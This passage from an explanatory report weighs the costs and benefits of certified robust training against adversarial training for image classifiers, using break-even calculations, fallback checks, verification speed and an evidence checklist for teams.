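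The break-even condition can account for these differences if the team weights each error by its harm. With h = 1 and r = 0, the 2025 MTL-IBP network broke even at an attack rate of 13%. That threshold would fall to 1.5% if all its extra natural errors were minor confusions given a tenth of the weight, and rise to 60% if they were missed pedestrians given ten times the weight.

Benchmark scores may not carry over to a new task either. Across three random seeds, Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network averaged 64.00% certified accuracy instead of 64.41%, which makes little difference. A change of a few points matters much more when the two networks are close. With p = 20% and h = 100, losing three points of certified accuracy on new data would raise the threshold from 1.5% to 2.8%. Such a loss is plausible because Kaulen and colleagues found that tuning on test images inflates published results,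 although the PGD network might also do worse on new data.

### What else the money could buy

More training data can improve natural accuracy, which certified training lowers. The value of that improvement depends on the attack rate. If q = 0.1% and h = 100, one point of natural accuracy prevents as much harm as ten points of robust accuracy. A year of weekly certified training costs $22,000, which could instead buy 22,000 labelled images at an assumed $1 each. For a rare disease or an unusual type of road, that many new examples might add several points of natural accuracy. A team can estimate this gain by training on half of its present data and measuring how much accuracy improves when it adds the other half.

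A run-time monitor looks for signs that the network is wrong, such as an unusual input or an answer that conflicts with the previous frame. The PGD network misclassifies 11.33% of unaltered images. A monitor that caught 30% of these errors and handed them to a person would prevent about 3.4 errors per 100 inputs, while switching to the 2025 MTL-IBP network would add almost ten. But the monitor will raise false alarms, and an attacker may be able to fool it along with the classifier. It is a better choice than certified training when most failures are accidental.

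Redundancy works only if the second system fails on different inputs, and certified networks tend to fail on the same ones. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the verifier could not certify any of Mao and colleagues' six networks on 2,350 of the 10,000 images. It certified at least four of the six on 5,913 images, so a majority vote would have a guarantee on only 59% of the 10,000. The best single network has a guarantee on 64% and takes far less time to train and verify.

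Adding a different kind of sensor can prevent much more harm than switching networks. For the earlier system with a million inputs a year, L = $1 and h = 100, if q = 1% and p = 50%, switching from PGD to the 2025 MTL-IBP network would prevent about $185,000 of harm a year. Keeping the PGD network and adding a laser scanner that independently prevented nine out of ten accidents would prevent about $675,000.

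The scanner also reduces the harm from both networks by 90%, so switching would then prevent only $18,500 of harm a year, less than the $22,000 cost of weekly retraining and verification. A team should therefore calculate the benefit of certified training after accounting for the protections it already plans to install.

### Checking each input and falling back

Certified training may be worth more if the system checks every input and passes the uncertain ones to a fallback, such as a human reader or a safe stop. With the 2026 network's certified accuracy of 66%, the system could refuse about a third of unaltered inputs.

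The share of inputs the system would refuse depends on how many of the network's wrong answers pass the check. The network classified 17.5% of the test images correctly but without a proof, and the check would refuse all of these. It misclassified another 16.5%, some of which would pass because the wrong answer is stable. The system would therefore refuse between 17.5% and 34% of inputs. If every wrong answer passed, a fifth of the accepted answers would be wrong.

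Without any attacks, the check is worthwhile only if using the fallback causes little loss. In the best case, the 34 refused inputs include all 16.5 ordinary errors, so each refusal must cause less than about half the loss of an ordinary error. In the worst case, the check refuses only correct answers and prevents no ordinary errors. A team should also test a simpler rule that refuses the inputs on which an adversarially trained network is least confident. This rule needs no verifier, but an attacker might be able to make the network confident in a wrong answer.

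The fallback needs enough time and capacity. A clinic that reads 1,000 scans a day would send at most 340 to a specialist, who might otherwise have read all of them. A car camera that takes 30 frames a second would produce up to ten refusals a second on average. Because successive frames are similar, the refusals could continue for as long as a difficult object stayed in view, and braking each time would itself be dangerous.

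Verification speed also changes which network is best. Kaulen and colleagues' MTL-IBP networks took an average of 47 seconds per image to verify. At that rate, complete verification of 1,000 scans a day would take 13 hours on one H100 and cost $39, although a network for full-size scans would probably take much longer. A car needs a fast check, so the table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 that Mao and colleagues certified with CROWN-IBP bounds alone.

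| Training | Natural accuracy | Certified by the fast check | Largest share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 54.57% | 45% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 54.86% | 45% |
| TAPS | 74.44% | 50.14% | 50% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 44.79% | 55% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 23.31% | 77% |

MTL-IBP, which depends on slow verification, is the worst choice here. TAPS may be the best compromise, since its refusal rate is at most five percentage points higher than CROWN-IBP's and its natural accuracy is almost seven points higher. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of relying on ever longer time limits. For run-time checks, faster verification would help more than another point of certified accuracy.

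### Evidence a project needs before paying

Each quantity in the break-even condition requires separate evidence. A team can start with the evidence that is easiest to gather and stop as soon as it is clear whether slower training is worthwhile.

1. **Accuracy on its own data.** The team can train one certified network with published settings and verify it with a 100-second limit. For a network like CNN7 and 10,000 small images, this takes about 22 hours on an H100 and costs about $65. The test set has to be large enough. If two networks differ in natural accuracy by five points and only one of them is right on 20% of images, a test on 500 images measures the difference to within about four points either way. With 10,000 images, the margin is less than one point.

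2. **The frequency and harm of the hazard.** The team should first set r = 0 and calculate the lowest attack rate at which certified training could pay. If the plausible rate is below that, no doubt about adversarial training can change the answer, and the project can stop. Finding no altered inputs in a random sample of 2,000 would show with 95% confidence that q is below 0.15%. This describes only the past, since an attacker may appear tomorrow. For natural disturbances, the team should record how often they stay within ε and how often they actually cause errors. Most are not worst-case changes, so counting them all as attacks would exaggerate the benefit.

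3. **A comparison on a matched budget.** Both networks should get the same architecture, training data and number of tuning trials, and the team should choose their settings on a validation set. Extra steps count towards the budget too. De Palma, for instance, acknowledges that his distillation method adds a non-negligible amount of computation to training or verification. The adversarially trained network also needs attacks from people who know how it works and have time to adapt. If they push its accuracy under attack below the other network's certified accuracy, the guarantee has a measured advantage. If they fail, the team still has to estimate p, but it has a better basis for a low figure.

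4. **The full cost.** This includes tuning, verification, every planned retraining and the engineers' time, as well as the fallback. If a specialist's second look at a scan costs $5, the clinic's 340 refusals could cost $1,700 a day, as much as all the computing needed to train and certify the small network once.
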